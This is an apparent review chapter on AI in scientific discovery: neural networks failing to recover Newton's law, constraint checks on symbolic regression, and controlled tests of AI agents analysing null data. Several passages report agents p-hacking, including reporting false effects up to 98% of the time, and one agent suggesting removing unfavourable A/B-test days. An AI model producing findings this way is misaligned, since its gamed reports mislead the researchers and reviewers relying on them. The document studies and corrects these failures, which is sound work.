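Researchers can also train a neural network to make predictions, then look for the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried this with planetary motion. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes each planet stays in place.

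Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing about gravitation. To test whether the network had gone beyond predicting orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained it to output the strength of the gravitational force. They gave it the correct forces for 9,000 systems, each with one star and one planet, and for two moments from each of 1,000 test systems. They then had it predict the force at other moments in the test systems, choosing moments that closely resembled the training examples. Finally, they ran PySR, a widely used equation-search program, separately on five random samples of 1,000 predictions each.

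Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. PySR returned a different formula for each sample.

| Sample | Force is proportional to | Quantities missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | m₁ |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) | m₂, r |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₂, r |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₂ |
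| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | m₁, r |

Three of the five equations leave out distance. The equation search's permitted operations could express Newton's law, so the search was not at fault. As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple method that was given the true masses and positions and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples.

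A second test measured the network's inductive bias. The team made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newtonian mechanics. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions on new orbits. If the network had relied on those quantities, it would have made similar predictions for orbits with similar values. Instead, it often made different predictions for such orbits, and similar predictions for orbits with very different values.

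The experiment shows that the network's force predictions did not follow one law. It does not show that the network contains five theories, because an equation search always returns a formula, and when the predictions are poor it will fit their errors. A light planet's path around a star also hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the path alone does not reveal the force on it. The two known forces from each test system helped supply the missing information. Vafa and colleagues also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies closer in mass, whose movements do carry information about both masses, and PySR still returned a wrong law, m₁/e^r.

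The researchers also ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions along an orbit and the force at ten of them, with the force neutrally labelled "outcome", and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, but they did not apply it reliably to numbers that weren't identified as forces. Later models may do better.

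Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network, and made three changes. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated, so it had to learn from data which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, so they gave their own network continuous coordinates. Small errors then grew quickly over a long prediction, so they added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its mistakes. Finally, they had the network predict from only the last two positions instead of the last 100.

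Limiting the network to fewer past positions had the largest effect on what it represented. Liu and colleagues tested which quantities they could compute as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. When the network saw two past positions, they could compute the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), but when it saw 100, they could do so only roughly (about 0.9). They could compute the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly when the network saw 100 positions, but less accurately when it saw two. The network that saw 100 positions had fitted an ellipse and continued it, much as Kepler would have done.

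The reply establishes less about discovery than it may appear to. For a short time step, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration to predict well, and for a planet of fixed mass, acceleration is proportional to force. The choice of two positions therefore supplied much of the answer, and the researchers knew to try it because they knew the form of Newton's law. Their simulated star also had the same mass throughout, so the network could not learn how force depends on mass. They acknowledge that their method finds only quantities that someone thinks to look for and does not produce an explicit law.

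Their most useful result for oversight is that the network given more positions at a time predicted orbits more accurately. Its ellipse drew on many positions, so an error in any one of them had less effect. A reviewer choosing between the two networks by their predictions would have rejected the one that represented forces.

An earlier project did obtain the explicit law. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They then ran PySR on the part of the network that computed the force between two bodies, and the best formula it found was Newton's law of gravitation. With it, they also estimated the masses almost exactly.

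Lemos and colleagues had built a good deal of physics into the network. It computed one force for each pair of bodies and applied it in opposite directions, as Newton's third law requires. It divided the total force on each body by an adjustable number to get the acceleration, so that number had to serve as the mass, as in the second law. The network received only the positions of bodies relative to one another, and the team rotated the whole solar system at random during training so that no direction was special. The method still had to find how the force depends on distance and mass. The data were also unusually clean, because NASA's Horizons service computes such positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations. The team acknowledges that no method can discover a theory without some assumptions, and the three orbit experiments support this.

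### Checks beyond simplicity

Assumptions like these can also be used to test a formula after a search returns it, often without new data. By Newton's third law, two bodies pull on each other equally, so swapping m₁ and m₂ must leave a force law unchanged. Each of the five formulas in the table contains only one of the masses, so all five fail this test.

They also fail in a limiting case, an extreme situation where the right answer is known. Gravity should fade to nothing at great distances, but it does not do so in any of the five. The same kind of check would have caught the cubic that fitted the student's spring, because it predicts a stretch of 2.5 centimetres with no weight attached. *AutoSR* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a historical example. Any formula for the light emitted by a hot black object had to match the measured spectrum. It also had to agree with the known laws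 for the total radiation and for how the peak shifts with temperature, and take the right form in the known limits.

Units provide another check. The fourth formula adds a distance to the inverse of a mass, which has no physical meaning. This check is weaker when a program is allowed to fit constants that have units, since a suitable constant can turn any quantity into a pure number.

Extrapolation is a stricter test because it checks an equation against data, or a known law, from outside the range of the search. In *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared programs on several such problems, including the growth of *E. coli* bacteria at different temperatures and acidities. An error of 1 on their measure is as bad as always predicting the average. The evolutionary program GP-GOMEA had an error of 0.37 within the range of the training data and 45 outside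 it.

To prevent such failures, Xiao and colleagues turned scientific knowledge into small programs that test each candidate formula. A language model reads a description of the problem and proposes constraints, such as that bacteria stop growing in extreme heat. Human experts compare the proposals with the data and discard the bad ones, and the model writes the rest as code. The resulting checker returns 1 for each formula that satisfies all the constraints and 0 otherwise. A formula that fails stays in the search with a lower score, and the penalty grows as the search goes on.

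The gradual penalty made a large difference only outside the training range. When Xiao and colleagues instead discarded every violator immediately, the error on the bacterial data hardly changed within that range (from 0.00132 to 0.00128). Outside it, the error rose from 0.0016 to 0.30, nearly 200 times as much. They argue that strict filtering removes formulas that a few more changes would have turned into good ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison covers a single dataset and the paper reports the best of several runs.

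A more serious risk is that the constraint itself is wrong. Until the mid-1950s, physicists assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish a process from its mirror image. Chien-Shiung Wu's experiment then showed that this symmetry is broken in beta decay, a form of radioactivity. A checker built on the old assumption would have rejected the correct account of beta decay. Xiao and colleagues prove that their constraints give better guarantees on new data, but the proof assumes that the true law satisfies the constraints. They also tested deliberately false constraints, under which *E. coli* grows best at 15°C and pH 4 instead of 37°C and pH 7. The results were about as good as with no constraints, because the data could still outweigh the penalty for violating them.

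Zhang and colleagues are stricter at the end of the process. In their system, one AI agent proposes formulas and another reviews them, and a formula that violates a mandatory requirement cannot be the accepted result, however well it fits. That is sensible for a requirement such as consistent units. When the requirement is an empirical regularity, it would be safer to report the best formula that violates it alongside the accepted one and name the constraint it breaks, since a much better fit could be the first sign of a surprising truth. Reports should also state which constraints the search enforced, because a formula gains no new support from passing a check it was built to pass.

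### Missing laws and memorised ones

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew that the program could build the true law from the variables and operations it had. In real research it may not be able to, because the law involves a quantity nobody measured or an operation the program does not use. In a small demonstration, Bomarito and Leser generated 25 noisy points from a bell curve, which requires an exponential, but allowed their program only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Nearly all of the 2,000 formulas in the final sample agreed closely over most of the range, yet all of them were false. Agreement among candidates shows that the data constrain the predictions over that range, but it is no evidence that the true law is among them.

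Language models may recall a famous equation they have read instead of inferring it from the data. Zhang and colleagues' system recovered all nine of the equations they selected. Three came from *cp3-bench* (2024), a set of test problems from cosmology and astroparticle physics, and none of 12 published programs had recovered them. The other six came from a collection of 111 known scientific equations, each rearranged to solve for an unusual variable. The best published system had recovered about 32% of that collection. Rearrangement makes simple recall harder, but a model that recognises the original equation can still rearrange it. The researchers cut off internet access but acknowledge that they cannot rule out knowledge memorised in training.

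They also selected the nine problems for their difficulty and report one successful run for each, so the result gives no general success rate. It also does not show which part of the system was responsible for the success. Zhang and colleagues propose running the system once with the full scientific background and once with only the data and variable names. They also propose testing it on newly constructed problems and unpublished data. A large drop in performance in either test would suggest that the original success depended on recognising the problem.

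Using prior knowledge is legitimate in real research, but it makes the recovery rate on textbook equations a misleading estimate of how often the same system will find laws that are not in any textbook. Recovery rates also don't measure false positives, because the data in these tests always contain a relationship. Measuring how often a program reports a law where none exists requires data that researchers know contain no relationship.

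## Controlled tests: false findings when AI agents analyse data

Researchers can create data with no real effect by shuffling a real dataset, or by randomly assigning people to a treatment that does nothing. They then count how often an AI agent reports an effect. An agent that ran one suitable test would do so at the rate the test allows, usually 5%. In two experiments from November 2026, agents that could choose their analysis after seeing the data reported false effects far more often, from about 11% to 98% of the time.

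### How repeated analysis creates false findings

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so a valid test has a false-positive rate of 5%. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests on data with no effects, the chance that all 20 come out negative is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A reader who sees only the significant test will think the risk of a false positive was 5%.

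The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive falls to 4.9%. But the analyst has to know how many tests there were, and the correction is too strict when the tests overlap.

Particle physicists have the same problem when they look for a new particle, which would show up as a bump in a graph of collision energies. They call it the look-elsewhere effect because the bump could be anywhere on the graph. To correct for it, they simulate many datasets that contain no new particle, run the whole search on each, and count how often the most striking bump is at least as striking as the one in the real data. In 2015 the ATLAS experiment at CERN found a bump at 750 gigaelectronvolts. Chance would produce a bump at least that strong at that energy about once in 21,000 tries,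 but somewhere in the search range about once in 56. The bump disappeared when physicists collected more data in 2016. The correction works because physicists write down the range they search and can repeat the search exactly.

### The search that nobody counted

An AI agent rarely leaves such a clear record. It may inspect a table, try several outcomes, drop some participants, change the statistical model and then report one result. Even with a complete log, reviewers cannot be sure how many tests the agent ran, because an agent that looks at a summary and ignores three unpromising outcomes has in effect tested all three without calculating a p-value.

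Users can also push an agent to search for a significant result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) covers experiments that compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. Some experimenters asked the agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, and in a number of sessions the agent suggested removing days with unfavourable readings. This is p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until its result is significant. The time it took analysts to run each comparison used to limit such searches, but an agent can run another with almost no effort. The practice could spread quickly, since 20% of the 1,260 social scientists surveyed in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) had already adopted agents that write and run analysis code.

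Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured the effect of an agent's own search. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked agents to report one "compelling, defensible finding", explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, and GPT-6-Luna in 97 of 99.

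Testing each of the 18 measurements once would produce a false positive in at most 90% of trials (18 × 5%), so Luna had almost certainly searched among subgroups or statistical models as well. The tests themselves were sound. When the researchers took programs that Luna had written in a companion experiment and ran them on fresh data with no effect, the programs reported an effect only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The errors came from choosing tests after seeing their results. Agents sometimes corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem because they had also chosen which analyses to count in the correction after seeing the data.

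An agent is a program, so researchers can reset it and run it again, much as physicists rerun their search on simulated collisions. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct a p-value after the agent has finished. They draw many smaller samples from the original data and run the agent's finished analysis on each. They then split the samples by whether the result is at least as significant as the original. They give samples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent and count how often the copies choose the original analysis. If the copies choose it more often when its result is that significant, the original p-value was too small.

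They tried this on a survey of 46 countries, after asking Luna for the most compelling finding about immigration and public support for welfare. Luna tested six survey questions and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which had a p-value of 0.0123. In the reruns, it chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 samples (15.8%) where the result was at least that significant, and in 32 of 500 (6.4%) where it was not. If there were no effect, 1.23% of datasets would fall in the first group and 98.77% in the second. Among the datasets on which Luna would choose this analysis, the share with a result at least this strong would be:

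0.0123 × 0.158 ÷ (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030

The result is weaker than Luna reported but still significant. A Bonferroni correction for the six tests in the log would have given a p-value of 0.074, which is not significant. That correction assumes the worst case, in which the agent always reports the smallest of several unrelated p-values, whereas the reruns measure how the agent actually chooses what to report.

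On the simulated trials, the correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1%, but it missed more real effects than a test specified in advance. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected the effect about 50% of the time, compared with 79% for the test specified in advance. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since the 5.1% figure required 640 reruns for each analysis. It assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately, behaves similarly on smaller samples, and returns to the same analysis reasonably often. In 19 of the 99 trials, no rerun returned to the same analysis. The procedure also cannot correct for a person who keeps rewording the request until the agent finds something, because the person, unlike the agent, cannot be restarted from scratch.

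### Locking the analysis before revealing the data

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, tried to prevent false findings instead of correcting for them. They took real records of book sales, online advertisements, beer ratings and Formula 1 results, and randomly assigned about half of the products, advertisements, users or drivers to an imaginary treatment that had no effect, so every significant result was a false positive.

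In this test, a language model could only write a program that predicted the outcome from earlier records, such as a product's past sales; it could not choose a new outcome or subgroup. Analysts often use such predictions to remove differences unrelated to the treatment, which makes the comparison more precise. Eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments and had ten rounds to revise their program after seeing the estimated effect and its p-value.

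| When the model chose its analysis | False positives |
|---|---|
| After seeing results from the same data | 11.1% |
| Before seeing each new batch of data | 6.8% |
| Before seeing any results | 7.5% |

Ten independent tests would have given at least one false positive 40% of the time. The rate was much lower here because all ten programs estimated the same effect on the same outcome, so their results were similar. Luna's 98% came from a task with far more freedom. A reviewer therefore needs to know both what an agent was allowed to change and how many rounds it had.

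The second row of the table shows the result of a procedure called "lock before reveal". It works as follows:

1. Researchers divide the participants into batches, ten in this study, and hide the treatment assignments and outcomes.
2. The language model proposes an analysis for the next batch, using only the description of the data and the batches already revealed.
3. The system fits the prediction model to earlier data and locks the whole analysis.
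4. The system reveals the batch, estimates the treatment effect with the locked analysis, and records the estimate permanently.
5. The language model may use the revealed results to improve its analysis, but only for later batches.
6. After the last batch, the system averages the recorded estimates, giving larger batches more weight.

Suppose, for example, that a customer will spend £10 with or without the treatment, and the locked program predicts £7 in both cases, which is £3 too low. Each customer has a 50% chance of treatment, so the method doubles this error to stand in for the half of customers who are in the other group. The customer contributes +£6 to the estimated effect if a coin flip puts them in the treatment group and −£6 if it puts them in the control group. The average is zero, which is the true effect. A program that predicts £9 contributes +£2 or −£2, which also averages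 zero but adds less noise. Even a poor program cannot bias the estimate, provided that nobody chose it after seeing which group each customer was in. A model that has seen the groups can choose a program whose errors happen to favour one of them.

To check that the order of events was responsible, He and colleagues took the programs proposed under "lock before reveal", ran them all on the complete data and reported the most significant result. The false-positive rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1% depending on the model.

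The 6.8% rate is still above the 5% that a valid test should give. Search probably did not cause the excess, because the first analysis had a similar rate without any search. Small samples may explain part of it, since the method's guarantee about false positives holds only for large samples and each Formula 1 batch had just 45 drivers. In a larger check with a real effect and 2,000 new random assignments, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time.

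An older safeguard is to search on one part of the data and test on the rest. Lock before reveal uses every batch for both searching and testing. Its confidence intervals were 17% to 19% narrower than those from a split that used three batches for the search and seven for the test.

Researchers can use the procedure only if they assigned the treatment at random with known probabilities. That rules out most of astronomy and most studies of existing medical records, where there is no random assignment to cancel the errors of a bad prediction. Researchers also need some earlier data to fit the first model, and they must be able to keep later outcomes hidden. If the agent has already seen the whole dataset, it is too late to lock anything. The guarantee applies only at a stopping point fixed in advance, so researchers cannot end the experiment as soon as the result looks good.

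### POPPER and evidence that can accumulate

Scientists often want to decide after each experiment whether to run another. With ordinary p-values, this inflates the false-positive rate, because each look at the data is another chance to get a significant result by luck. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number that researchers calculate from the data so that its average is at most 1 if there is no effect.

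An e-value can be thought of as the outcome of a bet. Suppose someone suspects that a coin lands heads too often. They start with £1 and bet on each toss, so that heads multiplies their money by 1.6 and tails by 0.4. If the coin is fair, the two multipliers average 1, so they gain nothing on average. Five heads in a row would turn the £1 into £10.49. With a fair coin, the chance of ever reaching £10 is at most 1 in 10, however long they play, because a higher chance would make the bet profitable on average. They can therefore stop as soon as they reach £10 and reject the claim that the coin is fair, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

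In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built an agent system called POPPER on this principle. It starts from a hypothesis, for example that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), an immune signalling protein. One agent works out what the data should look like if the gene had no such role and designs a test that could refute that assumption. This agent sees the names and descriptions of the available datasets but not their contents. A separate language model checks whether the test is relevant. Another agent then writes code to run the test and reports a p-value, which the system converts into an e-value (in the published example, 0.5 divided by the square root of the p-value).

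| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does ZAP70's protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway in immune cells? | No result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Do people with rare ZAP70 variants differ in immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

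The third test produced no p-value, but the published total implies that the system gave it an e-value of 0.5. After the fourth test, the product of the e-values was above 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis at a 10% error rate. Being able to stop at any time requires stronger evidence from a single test, which needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach an e-value of 10, whereas an ordinary test at the 10% level needs only 0.1.

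The philosopher Karl Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their hypotheses. Despite its name, POPPER instead tests the claim that there is no relationship, and treats rejecting that claim as support for the hypothesis. Rejecting it does not show that the relationship is the one the hypothesis proposes.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on shuffled data, with a target error rate of 10%. It wrongly accepted 10.3% of hypotheses in a collection drawn from published research in six fields, 8.2% of those about IL-2, and 8.5% of those about another immune protein, interferon-gamma. On the original data, it accepted 58% to 64% of the hypotheses the researchers treated as true. Nine computational biologists had similar error and success rates on the IL-2 task but took almost ten times as long. With so few participants, the comparison could have missed a real difference between the biologists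 and the system.

These error rates depend on three assumptions. One is that every test is relevant, meaning that if the main hypothesis is false, there is no real effect for the test to detect. Without the relevance check, the error rates rose to 13.4%, 34.0% and 30.0%. Shuffling each column of a table destroys the relationships between columns but keeps their averages, so an irrelevant test that compared two averages could still give a significant result. The language model also judged relevance more leniently than three of the researchers did. It rated 85% of 90 proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while the researchers passed 77%.

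The p-values must also be valid given all the information the agents had when they designed the test. Hiding the data from the designer helps, but the formal guarantee also requires that the agents' training did not depend on the data. This is hard to ensure for well-known public datasets, because a language model may have been trained on papers that report what the datasets contain. Finally, the decision to stop testing must depend only on data already used.

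A weak model can break the first two assumptions. Most of the tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and the same formula for combining the evidence, the error rate on the IL-2 task rose to 78%. Misinterpreting a p-value was the most common kind of failure, accounting for 36% of those that Huang and colleagues classified.

### Choosing the wrong test

E-values and locked analyses cannot repair a p-value from an unsuitable test. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer research in which an agent had to decide whether tumours with more mutations also contain a higher share of cancer cells. A few tumours with extreme values made a straight-line analysis highly significant. GPT-5.4 identified the outliers but still used the straight-line analysis and reported a relationship. A test based on the tumours' rank order, which limits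 the influence of extreme values, found no significant relationship.

To measure how often this happens, Miao and colleagues built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on published economics and biology papers and on teaching materials in medical statistics. Each task gives a question and a dataset but does not name a test. The harder tasks need specialised methods or contain flawed data. The researchers checked whether each model reached the same conclusion as the expert analysis, then whether its p-value was also close to the expert one.

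| Model | Right conclusion, easier tasks | Right conclusion, harder tasks | p-value also close, easier tasks | p-value also close, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 46.8% | 54.2% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1 (larger version) | 87.4% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 33.0% |

Each conclusion is either "significant" or "not significant", so a coin flip would be right half the time. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.4 did only a little better. Many of its correct conclusions also came with a p-value far from the expert one, so it may have used an unsuitable method.

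Fisher-R1 is a much smaller model that Miao and colleagues trained on simulated datasets with known answers. Most of the reward during training depended on how close its p-value was to the correct one. The training made it about as good as GPT-5.4 or slightly better on most measures, which suggests that practice with checkable answers can improve statistical judgement. It still failed often. The researchers examined 213 failures of the smaller version and attributed 78 to a badly specified statistical model or study design, including 29 wrong choices of test, and 65 to poor handling of flawed data. They found no case where it had set up the right analysis but miscalculated. Rerunning an agent's code would therefore miss these errors, so a reviewer has to check whether the test suits the data.

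The tested models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The expert answer is not always the only defensible one. Every task has a single question and a fixed 5% threshold, so a high score would not show that an agent can resist searching through many questions.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration no longer protects against false findings when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling thousands of documents. The researcher can try many prompts, find one whose labels support the desired conclusion, and only then register it.

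Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to restore the protection. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, analysis and a rule for which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released afterwards counts. Because that model is not available at registration, the researcher cannot tune the prompts to it. In the period they studied, the median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

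They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings and 20 models. In the first task, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by AI or not. The researchers assumed all the reviews were human-written, and counted a combination as a successful p-hack if the model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the second task, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, and a p-hack succeeded if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of them. The next model blocked 17 of 23 successful p-hacks in the first task (73.9%) and 32 of 44 in the second (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which the next model, Grok 4.20, blocked six of seven p-hacks.

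If the models in the food-diary test had guessed, they would have reached 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of apparent p-hacks would have failed on the next model anyway. The result is therefore good evidence that the protocol stops lucky findings, but weaker evidence that it stops prompts that strongly bias a model. Gunsilius and colleagues provide some support for the second claim. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to adopt an anti-immigration persona, 13 of 18 runs found that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no run produced a significant result that matched its persona.

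Public registries matter because a researcher could still register many versions and report only the one that worked. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not help much, because four of the six models released after the team's preregistration still had at least one combination that produced a false result. The method also does not prevent false findings from accidental patterns in a fixed dataset. If an agent finds such a pattern by searching a table of patient records, the same regression will give the same p-value whichever model runs it.

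### Errors that a valid test does not catch

All of these methods control how often chance produces a false finding. Even when they work, most positive results can be false if few of the tested hypotheses are true, as in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses. They also do not protect against biased data, confounding or a badly framed hypothesis.

More data can make a biased result look more convincing. Suppose a treatment does nothing, but a faulty instrument reads a tenth of a standard deviation too high for every treated patient. With 100 patients in each group, the bias is smaller than the typical chance difference between the groups, and a test will usually miss it. With 10,000 in each group, the bias is seven times the typical chance difference, and the p-value will be tiny. Locking the analysis in advance would not change this, and a replication with the same instrument would reproduce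 the false finding.

Confounding occurs when something else affects both quantities being compared. POPPER's second test asked whether ZAP70 and the IL-2 pathway genes are active in the same tissues. Both are active in T cells, a type of immune cell, so tissues with more T cells will show more of both whether or not ZAP70 regulates IL-2. The correlation would be real and its p-value valid, but it would not show that ZAP70 regulates IL-2. The error rates from shuffled data exclude such mistakes, because shuffling removes the confounding along with the effect. Random treatment assignment also removes confounding. The false-positive rates in this section therefore probably understate how often an agent would be wrong about causes in ordinary observational data.

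A hypothesis can also be so vague that its test cannot distinguish between its possible meanings. "This gene is related to that disease" could mean that the gene causes the disease, responds to it, or lies near another gene that causes it. A significant result supports all three, so an agent that reports that the gene causes the disease has made an error that the p-value does not measure.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* contrasts data analysis with software development, where running the code exposes many mistakes. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset gets no such correction. It can repeatedly change the data preparation, the model and the test, but it will mostly replace one explanation that fits the data with another. Choosing between them usually requires intervening in the world. To establish which genes regulate IL-2, Huang and colleagues took their reference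 answers from an experiment that had already altered genes across the genome and measured the effects.

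## Ratings and audits: how well scientists judge AI proposals

Scientists often read AI proposals to decide which ones to test experimentally. Their judgement can replace a test only if the proposals they rate highly are right more often than others. The little direct evidence on this is discouraging. When researchers carried out 43 ideas that experts had already rated, the ratings hardly predicted how well the projects turned out.

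### What scientists choose to pursue

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, its background and the authors' own hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to stating the authors' answer. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the remaining puzzles and backgrounds, and each author received five that differed clearly from one another.

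Participating scientists scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it. The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 (6%) took part. Removing careless and incomplete responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. Participants resembled non-participants in career length, publications, citations and past work involving AI, but the two groups may have differed in their attitudes to AI. This could matter because the invitation said AI had produced the ideas.

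Scientists were more willing to pursue ideas they thought were more likely to be true. When the same person rated one idea a point higher than another on probability, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher on average. The corresponding difference was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

The scientists also preferred AI hypotheses similar to their own. The team measured how close in meaning each AI hypothesis was to the scientist's own, on a scale where 1 means identical. An increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with ratings 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 points higher for feasibility and 0.32 points lower for novelty. It was also associated with 0.13 points more willingness to pursue the idea, beyond what those ratings would predict.

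This may be partly bias, but the authors had already studied the puzzle. If their data supported their own hypothesis, they had good reason to think a similar one was probable. A familiar idea may also suit the equipment and skills they already have. Bao and colleagues did not test the hypotheses, so we can't tell from their study whether the ratings reflect bias or knowledge.

Scientists' willingness to pursue an idea can also differ from their judgement of its quality. Frequently cited scientists were slightly less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses than less cited colleagues, but did not rate the hypotheses significantly lower on novelty, feasibility or probability. If a funder counted how many scientists wanted to work on an idea, the result would depend partly on which scientists answered.

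The lists that scientists judged almost never included a null hypothesis, meaning a prediction that an effect is absent. In one example, the authors expected that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not affect their hostility to the opposing party, while two language models predicted that it would. Authors proposed a null hypothesis in about 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did.

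Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this habit from a literature that rarely publishes negative results. Their instructions, which asked for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses, may also have contributed. The authors also had an advantage because they knew their preliminary results. The gap is less than one paper in 100, but it matters for oversight because raters can only choose among the ideas they see. If all five ideas predict an effect, someone has to add the possibility that there is none.

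### Ideas before and after someone tried them

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether an idea's ratings hold up once someone carries out the idea. It reused ideas from an earlier study, all for new ways of prompting language models. Human researchers had written some, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the others. Experts had already rated them all.

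Si and colleagues randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, without revealing its source. Nineteen of the ideas came from humans and 24 from the agent. The researchers had three months to carry out their ideas and write short papers on the results, and spent an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and their code.

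| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterward they scored lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The evidence for the drop is stronger, because the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

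Effectiveness is the closest measure of whether a hypothesis is true, since each idea amounts to a claim that a new method works better than existing ones. On the final reviewers' scale, 6 means noticeable improvements in some settings, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means mostly no improvement. Experts had expected the AI ideas to bring noticeable improvements, but the experiments mostly did not show them.

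In this study, an idea's score on paper barely predicted its score in practice, which matters to anyone who uses ratings to choose experiments. The correlation between the two overall scores, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none, was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For effectiveness, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.02. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to do somewhat worse (−0.32).

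These figures are imprecise because the study included only 24 AI ideas. The data on effectiveness are compatible with any correlation from about −0.25 to 0.54, so ratings may have some predictive value that the study was too small to detect. The ideas also came from one kind of research and one AI agent. But no larger experiment of this kind has shown that experts can tell from reading AI ideas which ones will succeed.

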